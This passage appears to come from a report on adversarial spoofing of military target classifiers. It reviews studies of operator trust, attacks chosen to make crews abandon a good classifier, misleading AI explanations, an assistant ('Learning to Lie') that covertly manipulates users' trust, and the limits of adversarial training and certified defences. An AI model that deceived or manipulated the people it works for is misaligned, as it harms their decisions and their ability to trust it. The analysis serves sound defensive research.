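
Larger changes to an image do cause people to make mistakes. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked 600 people to read handwritten digits with no time limit. An attack that changed a few chosen pixels lowered accuracy from 96.8 to 94.2 per cent, while one that changed pixels across the whole image lowered it from 97.8 to 82.7 per cent. In a separate task with the first kind of attack, people rated digits as less like the originals the more the attack had changed them. An operator may therefore notice that something is wrong with a picture without being able to say what it shows, and that could be reason enough to pause before firing.

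Studies disagree on whether an operator could predict the particular mistake a machine will make. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the wrong label, and suggests that this ability might help defend against attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. In its experiments, agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. An operator would do better to identify the object independently and compare that answer with the machine's label.

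All this research assumes that the operator can see a picture and that the deception is designed to fool only the machine. A convincing wooden launcher fools both the operator and the machine. In an image taken from high altitude, a vehicle may occupy too few pixels for a person to recognise. A radar track gives the officer no picture, and if false echoes have given the track the speed and height of a missile, the officer reads the same false values on the screen. If the screen shows only "hostile, 0.93", the officer has even less to check.

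### Is a person in the loop a safeguard?

The case for a human check is fairly good when the operator can see the object. Cadets who had a few seconds and could see a wing rarely followed the algorithm when it was wrong, and most attacks that fool image classifiers do not fool people. The opposing view is that a crew with only seconds to decide has nothing to check the label against, so its approval is a formality.

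The decision rule makes it possible to say what a check must achieve. Suppose a reviewer sees every "hostile" label before the crew fires, and rejects a share c of the false ones and, by mistake, a share b of the correct ones. The review multiplies the label's likelihood ratio by

(1 − b) / (1 − c).

In the earlier example, where the enemy manipulates 10 per cent of harmless tracks, an object labelled "hostile" has a 0.906 probability of being hostile, and the crew needs 0.95 to fire. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct labels, they must catch at least 52 per cent of the false ones to reach 0.95. A reviewer with a clear picture who catches 90 per cent would raise the probability to 0.989. But one who sees only the spoofed track will reject false and correct labels about equally often, so the probability stays at about 0.906, even though the review has taken time and let some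 real attackers through.

A person is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that they can tell false labels from correct ones, and to do that they need evidence the enemy has not corrupted. A crew watching the 340-knot track can usually get such evidence in time, but a crew facing a sea-skimming missile can't, so the opposing view is largely right in that case.

The existing experiments probably overstate how well people check machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, Holbrook and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues all had participants answer before seeing the advice. A crew often sees the label first and may never form its own view. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, started with a symbol that labelled the aircraft a missile. A display could hide the label until the operator has answered, which would protect the operator's independent judgment but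 use up seconds.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Months of correct labels from a classifier could therefore make people less likely to check its output by the time an enemy tries to deceive it.

Sometimes the important check happens well before an operator sees anything. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. Operators who spent longer on each name would still have been working to that standard.

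## What happens to trust when users know, or find out, that the classifier can be deceived?

If months of correct labels make a crew complacent, an obvious remedy is to warn them that an enemy can deceive the classifier. The crew might then trust every label less, get better at telling sound labels from spoofed ones, or take longer to decide. All three can happen together, but the labels become more useful only if the crew gets better at telling which ones are sound.

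As with the human reviewer described earlier, a warning helps only if the crew then rejects a larger share of false labels than of correct ones. If the crew rejects 30 per cent of "hostile" labels regardless of whether they are correct, the labels it still accepts are no more reliable than before, and the crew ignores 30 per cent of the real attackers that the classifier caught. A questionnaire could show the same fall in trust whether or not the crew had become better at telling false labels from correct ones. If the warning also slows decisions, the delay matters little against a distant drone, but the crew can lose its only chance to fire on a sea-skimming missile.

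### Officers and pilots under attack

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 32 Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios, some of which included a cyberattack that interfered with the vehicle. An automated "sentinel" could alert the officer, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

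The more suspicious the officers were, the slower and worse their responses. An alert made them more suspicious only when it came with an attack. When the sentinel raised a false alert, 95.3 per cent of responses were highly desirable. When it missed an attack, the officers still grew suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues classed 21.9 per cent of the responses to missed attacks as over-reliance and 17.2 per cent as less desirable. These percentages fit 14 and 11 responses out of 64, or two such scenarios per officer. With so few responses, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be between about 13 and 33 per cent.

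This doesn't show that suspicion harmed the officers' decisions. An attack without an alert arouses suspicion and also makes the right response harder to find, so suspicion would accompany worse decisions even if it helped. The result for false alerts is more encouraging. The officers seem to have checked the vehicle, found nothing wrong and carried on, telling false alerts from real ones rather than becoming generally distrustful. But a vehicle under attack may behave oddly in front of its operator, whereas a radar track built from false echoes may show nothing odd. Gay and colleagues also note that armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews, so some of the over-reliance may come from training.

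Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested civilian pilots in a situation closer to spoofing, though it involved no classifier. In a simulator, 22 pilots flew an approach to Munich that required them to turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, the researchers falsified the beacon's signal so that the cockpit needle swung round eight miles out, as it normally does when an aircraft passes overhead. A pilot who believed the needle might turn too early. Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, which was deliberately vague, an air traffic controller said that a cyberattack might have compromised the aircraft's systems, then forbade further radio contact so that the pilot could not ask for details.

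| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early turns, beacon falsified | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Early turns, beacon normal | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Workload out of 100, beacon falsified | 48.9 | 41.7 |
| Workload out of 100, beacon normal | 24.1 | 37.0 |

The total number of errors was the same with and without the warning. Three fewer pilots turned early when the warning was true, and three more turned early when it was false. At these rates, a warning would have to be true about half the time to prevent more errors than it caused. The numbers are so small that chance could explain both differences, but the workload scores show a similar pattern with stronger statistical evidence. Pilots found the flight easier when a warning explained what they were seeing and harder when it did not.

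False warnings also drew the pilots' attention away from flying. Over a 25-second period, pilots spent 60 per cent of their viewing time on the basic flight instruments when the beacon was normal and there was no warning, but 39 per cent after a false warning. An officer who starts looking for signs of spoofing may likewise stop watching the track's height and speed.

The warning had no overall effect on the pilots' reported trust in the aircraft's systems, but the attack lowered it. Without a warning, average trust was 5.49 out of 7 among pilots with a normal beacon and 3.95 among those with a falsified one. That comparison is not fully reliable, because the pilots under attack happened to be far more experienced, averaging about 6,060 flying hours against 950. The comparison between warned and unwarned flights avoids this problem because it involves the same pilots, but those under attack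 met the same trick twice, and some may have recognised it the second time.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

Commanders might prefer a standing instruction to a warning before each attack. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with 131 students and online volunteers. Participants sorted pictures into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had written. Some judged whether photographs were real or computer-generated, and others sorted coloured shapes by rules they had practised. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, then 75, 60 and 45 per cent in three successive blocks of 24 pictures, and then 90 per cent again.

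Both groups read that the AI was very good, might still make some errors, and was worth using. One group also read that some errors could be obvious to people, that intuition was useful for spotting the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with a statistic from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer. It is

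d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is, for example, the share of fake photographs that a person calls fake, F is the share of real ones that the person calls fake, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0, and one who is right 84 per cent of the time in both categories has a d′ of about 2. Calling everything fake more often raises H and F together and need not improve d′.

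Correct advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the group given the neutral instruction and by 0.85 in the group given the sceptical one, a small but statistically credible difference. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the sceptical group, a difference that could easily be chance. The sceptical instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and gave people little or no protection against bad advice.

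The effects were small and varied between versions of the experiment. The sceptical group did better in the laboratory version with shapes and worse in the online version of the same task. Both groups knew that the AI could err, so the experiment can show only the effect of how that fact was presented, not the effect of knowing it. The sceptical group was not told what a wrong answer would look like. Telling people to "remain cautious" gives them no new evidence, so it is not surprising that it failed to improve discrimination. A specific instruction, such as to call the carrier about any "hostile" track in the landing pattern, might help a crew more because it would bring in evidence from another source.

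People were no better at spotting errors after a run of bad advice than before it. Peters and Scharlau had expected them to improve, because they would have learned to check the advice. Average sensitivity (d′) was 2.0 before the run, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. Across the session, people followed 45 per cent of the wrong advice and 86 per cent of the correct advice.

### Seeing a failure without suspecting an attack

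People who encounter spoofing without a warning have to think of deception for themselves. Gontar and colleagues describe a model of this process by Grazioli, who studied how people detect deceptive information online. In this model, a person notices something that contradicts their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines those that pass into a judgement. Someone who never considers deception can't reach the right answer, however carefully they test other explanations.

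Research on automated driving suggests that many people do not consider that a classifier can be deceived. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) surveyed 100 American car owners, showing them pictures of a normal stop sign, a stop sign altered to fool a classifier, a clean road, and a road with a dirty-looking patch that makes a car's software lose the lane. Participants, who were not told of any tampering, noticed that the altered scenes looked different and rated the AI as less capable than a human driver. Even so, their average rating of the AI on altered scenes was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they leaned towards believing that it would cope. They overestimated the AI most on the dirty road.

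Participants then watched an 11-second video in which one of the attacks succeeded and the car either ran the stop sign or swerved into an oncoming truck. They said they would want to take over the controls, but they did not believe an attack had caused the failure. Zhang, Chen and Xiong suggest that participants drew on their own driving experience, in which a dark patch on the road means ice or water. A sailor who has often seen airborne sand produce false tracks might similarly attribute a spoofed track to sand.

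Other studies of altered signs have had similar results. *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, by Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, used a maliciously altered stop sign to examine what drivers believe about AI. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (2021) reports that earlier research of this kind found that drivers overestimated the AI's ability to identify the sign. When Garcia, Chen and colleagues tested several signs and two kinds of attack, participants rated the AI as less capable than themselves. These findings are compatible because a person can rate an AI below a human and still expect it to read a sign that it will misread.

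All these studies measured beliefs about a machine's ability, not whether people relied on it while someone was deceiving it. Li, Gao and colleagues come closer to measuring behaviour in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, which uses a driving simulator to study whether explanations help drivers understand different attacks and take over in time.

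### One mistake among fourteen images

Users may also find out that a classifier is fallible by watching it fail. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 online participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw a classifier label 14 images. For some it made no mistakes, and for the others it raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or a random one in between. Other volunteers had judged beforehand which false alarms seemed severe. After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

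Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant said the classifier had "only" made one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

Freel and colleagues emphasise the military setting because comparisons between individual conditions reached statistical significance only there. Among participants playing military operators, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. Among those playing moderators, the gap was 0.55 points and not significant. A significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and the setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, alone or in combination with timing and severity. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so the study could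 easily have missed a real difference of 0.55 points. The participants were also civilians playing a role.

Their response to late errors can be reasonable, because an enemy can change the classifier's reliability, and recent errors then deserve more weight. If reliability never changed, the response would be a bias, since one false alarm in 14 is the same error rate wherever it falls. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that spoofing has begun, that spoofing makes half the labels wrong while it lasts, and that the classifier otherwise errs once in 14 labels. A single error raises the chance of spoofing to 27 per cent. If five correct labels follow, the chance falls below 2 per cent. On these assumptions, people are right to trust the classifier least immediately after an error. An enemy can exploit this reasoning by attacking once and then waiting, because the correct labels that follow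 will restore the crew's confidence.

A stronger reaction to severe errors can also be sensible. A severe false alarm gives no more information than a mild one about how often the classifier errs, but it reminds the user that a mistake can do serious harm. Under the decision rule, the greater the harm from firing wrongly, the higher the probability the crew should require before it fires.

Freel and colleagues did not measure whether participants would still have acted on the labels despite this distrust. They measured trust only once, at the end, so participants who saw a late error had no later successes to judge by. They also left out missed threats and did not suggest to participants that the error was an attack. People who learn that an enemy caused a false alarm might lose more trust, because the enemy could choose to cause another, or less, because the classifier would otherwise have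 been right.

### Attacks that make people abandon a good classifier

An enemy can use visible errors to make a crew stop using a classifier that works. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested which errors would do this best. They asked 225 online participants to identify the birds in 26 photographs, choosing from nine kinds. For each photograph, participants answered, saw a real image classifier's answer and then gave a final answer. The classifier was 96 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs.

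The researchers attacked five of the first 16 photographs with small computed changes, using full access to the model. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others chose the photographs that people were most likely to feel sure about. To find these, they had 179 other people identify birds unaided, treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence, and trained a second model to predict it. They left the last ten photographs unaltered, and the classifier identified all ten correctly.

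Participants who had seen the classifier fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often on those last ten (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). It made no significant difference whether the attack produced a random wrong answer or the least plausible one. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a machine by the cases they are sure about. Errors are obvious on easy photographs but may go unnoticed on hard ones.

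This is rather weak evidence that the attack is powerful. The choice of photographs explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the classifier. When a participant's first answer differed from the classifier's, the choice had no significant effect on how often they switched. Every participant experienced attacks, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much trust the attacks destroyed in total. The participants' caution was also partly reasonable, because they had just seen the classifier fail on nearly a third of the photographs and could not know that the attacks had stopped.

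Lu and colleagues then designed an attacker that decides before each task whether to strike. It treats trust as a hidden state, which it estimates from whether the person accepted or rejected earlier advice. In the simulations, its payoff was

U = 0.5R − cA,

where R is the number of times the person rejects the classifier's advice, A is the number of attacks and c is the cost of each, including the risk of exposure. If c is 0.2, an attack is worthwhile only when it leads to more than 0.4 extra rejections on average, counting later tasks as well as the present one. When attacks had a moderate cost, this attacker did better than one that struck at random, always, never or on every easy task. But it did so against simulated people, some of whom Lu and colleagues modelled on their participants' behaviour. A real enemy would rarely see which labels a crew accepts, though it could see whether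 a ship changes course, sends a warning or fires.

At sea, such an attack might make the classifier label a friendly jet "hostile" when the crew can plainly see that the label is wrong. The enemy would not need to hide the manipulation, since it wants the crew to notice the error. After several such errors, the officers might dismiss a correct label on a drone.

In the game described earlier, a crew that fires on every "hostile" label loses an extra 741 points a month when the enemy manipulates the classifier. If it ignores the labels when the enemy isn't manipulating them, it loses an extra 285 a month. But distrust may last long after the enemy has stopped. If a month of spoofing leads the crew to ignore the classifier for the next three months, it loses an extra 855 points, more than it lost to the spoofing.

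In the model described earlier, Fan and colleagues assumed an enemy with the opposite aim, who waits until the crew relies on the classifier and then exploits that reliance. A defender who switches off the classifier whenever they suspect deception gives the enemy Lu and colleagues describe what it wants, while one who ignores small failures to preserve confidence helps the enemy in Fan and colleagues' model. Lu and colleagues suggest giving extra protection to the cases that people find easy, or planting decoys among them to catch the attacker.

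### Attacks that keep people's trust in wrong answers

An attacker may be able to change what the user sees as well as what the machine's sensors receive. Unlike spoofing, this requires access to the software that produces the display or the explanation. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) examined how far a misleading explanation could preserve trust in a wrong answer. Each of 205 participants saw 40 general-knowledge and academic questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written a persuasive case for each. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

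Participants relied on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone tended to be the most convincing, and flattery tended to work less well.

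The near-equal scores show that people who depended on the explanations could not tell right answers from wrong ones, but they are weaker evidence that the persuasive writing caused this. Style did affect trust, which fell sharply when styles were mismatched, such as a formal proof in a flattering tone. But every wrong answer came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one, simply because they did not know the subject. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. Trust of about 4.5 out of 7 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were unsure rather than firmly deceived.

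Knowledge gave people some protection against wrong answers, which they trusted about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. Someone who can recognise an aircraft can reject a bad argument about it, as the West Point cadets mostly rejected bad advice when they could see a wing. An officer who has only a radar track can't recognise the aircraft by sight and so lacks this protection.

Explanations of this kind are too long for the fastest decisions. They ran from about 75 to 200 words, which would take roughly 20 to 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An attacker trying to influence a crew with 15 seconds to decide would need something shorter, such as a false reason beside the label ("speed matches cruise missile"). Long explanations are a more realistic danger for staff who approve target lists over minutes or hours.

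*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that continuously manipulated the trust of three people who were answering trivia questions with it. The people did not know that it was working against them. It learned to predict how their trust in it would change and used the predictions to steer the group's decisions. It was able to harm the team using either of two models of trust. The assistant could presumably earn trust with good answers and then exploit that trust with a bad one, but a wartime enemy could do this only if it controlled the software.

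### Winning trust back

When engineers correct a weakness that an enemy has been exploiting, the crew has a better classifier but more reason to remember its failures. In the experiments with ordinary errors, people mostly went back to relying on the machine quickly. Peters and Scharlau's participants regained their earlier performance as soon as the advice improved. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, some of the social media moderators thought the classifier was bad after it got the first image wrong, but thought well of it after 13 correct labels. Participants in the military role were more inclined to say that a severe early mistake still counted. In the 2026 study of explanations, runs of correct answers gradually restored trust that detected attacks had reduced.

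*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that responds to how much its user trusts it. Giving reasons for its advice made users less likely to reject good advice when their trust was low, and giving reasons against its advice made them less likely to follow bad advice when their trust was high. Forcing users to slow down also reduced over-reliance, but it did not help those who relied on the assistant too little.

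In war, a system that gives users reasons to follow its advice whenever their trust falls will do so even when their trust has fallen because an enemy is deceiving the system. Engineers would need to know which labels are correct before they could decide whether the crew should trust the classifier more or less. A run of correct labels isn't enough to justify more trust, because an enemy can stop the deception for a while. The crew has a better reason to return to the classifier if engineers can show which manipulation caused the errors and that it no longer works.

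### Testing disclosure on military users

The studies that bear on these questions measured different things, and most of them relied on what people said about their trust.

| Study | Participants | Stated trust or suspicion | Response to right and wrong outputs | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and colleagues | 32 Air Force officers | Yes | Partly, through true, false and missing alerts | Yes |
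| Gontar and colleagues | 22 pilots | Yes | Yes, through early turns | No |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 volunteers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Chen and Xiong | 100 drivers | Yes | Expectations only | No |
| Freel and colleagues | 364 volunteers | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | 225 volunteers | Yes | No, since all the final outputs were right | No |
| Fan and colleagues | 205 volunteers | Yes | Trust only | No |

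None of these researchers told military users that a classifier was vulnerable to adversarial inputs and then recorded which of its labels they accepted. Gay and colleagues came closest, but the officers in their study were watching for a cyberattack on a vehicle. Someone may have run a direct test, and armed forces have reasons to keep such results secret, but no such test is widely cited in the published research on trust.

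A useful test would give trained operators a mixture of correct labels, ordinary errors and spoofed labels. One group would learn nothing about spoofing, a second would learn that it is possible, and a third would also learn what it looks like and which independent source to check. The researchers would then compare how often and how quickly each group accepted each kind of label. Peters and Scharlau's volunteers accepted wrong advice 45 per cent of the time. If the uninformed group accepted spoofed labels at that rate and disclosure lowered it to 35 per cent, the researchers would need about 370 independent judgements of spoofed labels in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A study in which 32 officers each face two missed attacks provides only 64 such judgements.

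## How much can testing and mathematical guarantees establish before use?

Before a crew uses a classifier, engineers can test it, including by having colleagues try to deceive it. These tests can include realistic deceptions, but only ones that somebody thought of and had time to try. For some classifiers, engineers can also prove that no input change below a certain size will alter the label, but the limits they can prove today are tiny compared with what an enemy can do to a real aircraft or vehicle.

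### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the classifier labels n test tracks and gets every one right. If its true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 clean trials, the engineers can claim an error rate below 1 per cent. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The earlier Patriot example used a rate of one friendly sortie in 10,000 mistaken for a missile. To claim that the classifier's rate is lower than that, the engineers would need about 30,000 clean trials.

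Independent trials are hard to arrange. If the 300 tracks come from ten flights, and the classifier tends to get either all or none of a flight's tracks right, the test amounts to about ten independent trials and supports a limit of only 26 per cent.

An enemy breaks the other assumption, that the traffic at sea will resemble the test. If the classifier fails on one possible track in 200, it has a 22 per cent chance of passing the 300-trial test without an error. An enemy who tries tracks at random will need 200 attempts on average to find a failure, and can then fly that track every time. Extending the test to 3,000 tracks would probably reveal a weakness of this size, but it could miss a smaller one that the enemy could still exploit.

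### Testing with an attacker

To learn how a classifier handles spoofed inputs, engineers have to attack it themselves. They begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the 340-knot track, they might assume that the enemy has a captured copy of the classifier, can fit a drone with reflectors but can't tamper with the ship's computers, and wants the drone labelled friendly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when an attacker who fits the threat model tries to cause errors.

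For the toy aircraft classifier described earlier, engineers can calculate the worst case exactly. An enemy that can change each feature by up to ε can lower z by at most 12ε + 8ε, or 20ε. The drone starts at z = 2.6, so it keeps its "hostile" label whenever ε is below 0.13. The attack that succeeded used 0.15. A neural network has no such simple sum, so testers usually run the strongest attacks they know and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Their figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on some of those inputs.

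Testers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its defences. In the 2023 study for the US Air Force, the National Academies thought that attacks needing unimpeded access to the model were unlikely to be practical against protected military systems. But they acknowledged that an attack developed on a more accessible model may transfer to the protected one. Secrecy also gave little protection in RAND's experiment, so full knowledge is a sensible, if pessimistic, assumption for a test.

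### Training against the attack

The most direct way to raise robust accuracy is *adversarial training*, in which engineers attack the model while they train it. They look for weights w that

minimise the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; w), y) over all |δᵢ| ≤ ε ],

where, as before, x is the input, y the correct label, δ the change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the engineer's. In practice, a computer takes a batch of training pictures, spends several steps looking for the most damaging allowed change to each, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and moves on to the next batch. If each attack takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much computing. The inner search is also only approximate, so a model can learn to resist the changes the computer found and remain open to worse ones.

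Three recent papers show how well this approach now works on photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for public models on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones, and *Auto-ART* (2026) examines ten models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. All three let the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

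| Source | Pictures | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (eleven models) | ImageNet | 4 levels | 70–79% | 39–54% |
| *VanillaBench* | ImageNet | 4 levels | 50–84% | 26–64% |
| *VanillaBench* | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 82–94% | 27–64% |
| *Auto-ART* | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Not given | 43–71% |

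The top CIFAR-10 figures differ by seven points, so the ranges indicate the general level rather than the best model's result. In most settings, robust models were also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* found a substantial loss even between robust and ordinary models of the same design, so the training itself seems responsible. One explanation is that ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that are useful until someone alters them, and adversarial training stops the model from using those patterns. A navy might therefore have to accept more ordinary false alarms to reduce the number an enemy can cause.

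A model's measured accuracy depends on which attack is used to test it. The ImageNet results include two attacks, one that takes 100 small gradient steps and AutoAttack, which combines several methods. All eleven models were less accurate under AutoAttack, by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Two of them also swapped rank, scoring 48.4 and 46.0 per cent under the simpler attack but 42.4 and 43.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

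The highest-scoring of the eleven models classified 75.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and 53.6 per cent under AutoAttack. The attack therefore succeeded on 29 per cent of the photographs that the model would otherwise have got right (21.4 of every 75). In the earlier firing example, the crew could act on a "hostile" label if fewer than 32 per cent of the enemy's attempts succeeded. That threshold doesn't apply to this model, because it assumed a 2 per cent false-alarm rate on unaltered tracks and the model gets a quarter of unaltered photographs wrong. The percentages also can't serve as estimates for a radar, because AutoAttack's task differed from a spoofer's. It was easier in that any of 999 wrong labels counted as success, but harder in that the attack could change each pixel value by only 1.6 per cent of its range.

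### Why many published defences failed

Suppose engineers protect the toy classifier by rounding its score to the nearest tenth. The drone's 0.93 becomes 0.9 and stays there if the height or echo changes slightly. The gradient is now zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to go in. A tester who runs only this attack will wrongly report that the defence works. An attacker who knows about the rounding will calculate the gradient from the unrounded score and find the same change as before, which lowers the score to 0.40.

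An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence, like the attack on the rounded score. Many published defences looked strong because their inventors had not tried hard enough to design such an attack. When researchers reran published evaluations with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was almost always lower than the original papers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that many researchers use for these comparisons, generally excludes defences that depend on randomness or on an extra optimisation step during use, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. It makes an exception for those with provable guarantees and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks against listed models.

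Testers can look for signs that a defence is merely hiding the gradient. An attacker with the full model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so doing worse is one such sign. *Auto-ART* checks for a large gap between the two kinds of attack before accepting a result. It also measures the size of an attacker's changes in several ways, because a model trained to resist slight changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

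Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in defences against patches. US Army researchers said in AFCEA's *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning* that a brute-force attack with full access to a model almost always breaks it, given enough time. Meyers (2025) adds in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that attackers can often generate adversarial examples quickly enough to have a computational advantage over defenders.

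### A guarantee built from random noise

A defender can escape this cycle only by proving that no change below some size will alter the label, including changes nobody has invented yet. *Randomized smoothing* does this for large neural networks. RobustBench cites a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defence with this guarantee.

The method wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. A computer makes many copies of the incoming picture and adds independent random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is above one half, no change to the original picture can alter the answer as long as its length is less than

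R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This version of the formula treats all the other labels together as a single rival.

The proof depends on the overlap between two clouds of noise. When an attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud still lies where the old one was if the shift is small compared with σ. The probability of the winning label can therefore fall only so far. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and p falls to

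Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − length/σ).

This stays above one half exactly when the length is less than R.

The toy classifier is a good check on the formula because its boundary is flat. With σ = 0.5, the classifier would label 64 per cent of the drone's noisy copies "hostile", and the formula gives R = 0.18, exactly the distance from the drone to the decision boundary. The successful attack changed each feature by 0.15, a combined change of length 0.21, which is just outside the guarantee.

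The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, using the same statistics as for the tests described earlier. If 300 copies all get the same label, the defender can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99. The enemy can't invalidate this claim by choosing a difficult picture, because the defender draws the noise after the picture arrives. At 95 per cent confidence, though, up to one guarantee in twenty could be overstated, so engineers usually require higher confidence and more copies.

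For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, R is about 1.16. This is enough to cover a change of 0.003 to every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. It would also cover a change of 0.5 to five values, or fewer than two colour pixels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 produces a change of length

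√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43,

about 37 times the guaranteed radius. To cover it with p still at 0.99, the defender would need σ of about 18.6, and noise that strong would bury a picture whose values run only from 0 to 1.

Using more copies helps only a little. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only from 1.16 to about 2.0. If the computer processes the copies one at a time and each takes a millisecond, 300 copies take 0.3 seconds and 100,000 take 100 seconds, nearly as long as the 340-knot track takes to cover ten nautical miles.

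Even a large radius would not mean that the label is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a returning jet as a missile, the guarantee means only that small changes to the picture won't correct the error. The mathematics would also work on a list of track measurements, but an enemy who flies a drone at a jet's height and speed changes those measurements by thousands of feet and hundreds of knots. If a guarantee covered changes that large, the classifier would have to give the same label to aircraft it is supposed to tell apart.

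### Guarantees against patches

Since a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, researchers have designed guarantees that assume a limit on where the attacker can change the picture, but not on how large the changes are. Salman and others, quoted by the National Academies, describe these guarantees as covering any change within a bounded, contiguous region.

One such method uses narrow strips of the picture instead of noisy copies. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide and the classifier labels one vertical strip at a time, 19 pixels wide, starting at each column in turn and wrapping round at the edge. Each strip's label counts as one vote, which makes 224 votes. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 19 − 1 = 68 strips. In the worst case, all 68 votes switch from the correct label to a single rival, which reduces the lead by 136. If the correct label leads by more than 136 votes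 before the attack, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever is printed on it. With two possible labels, the correct one needs at least 181 of the 224 votes to have that lead.

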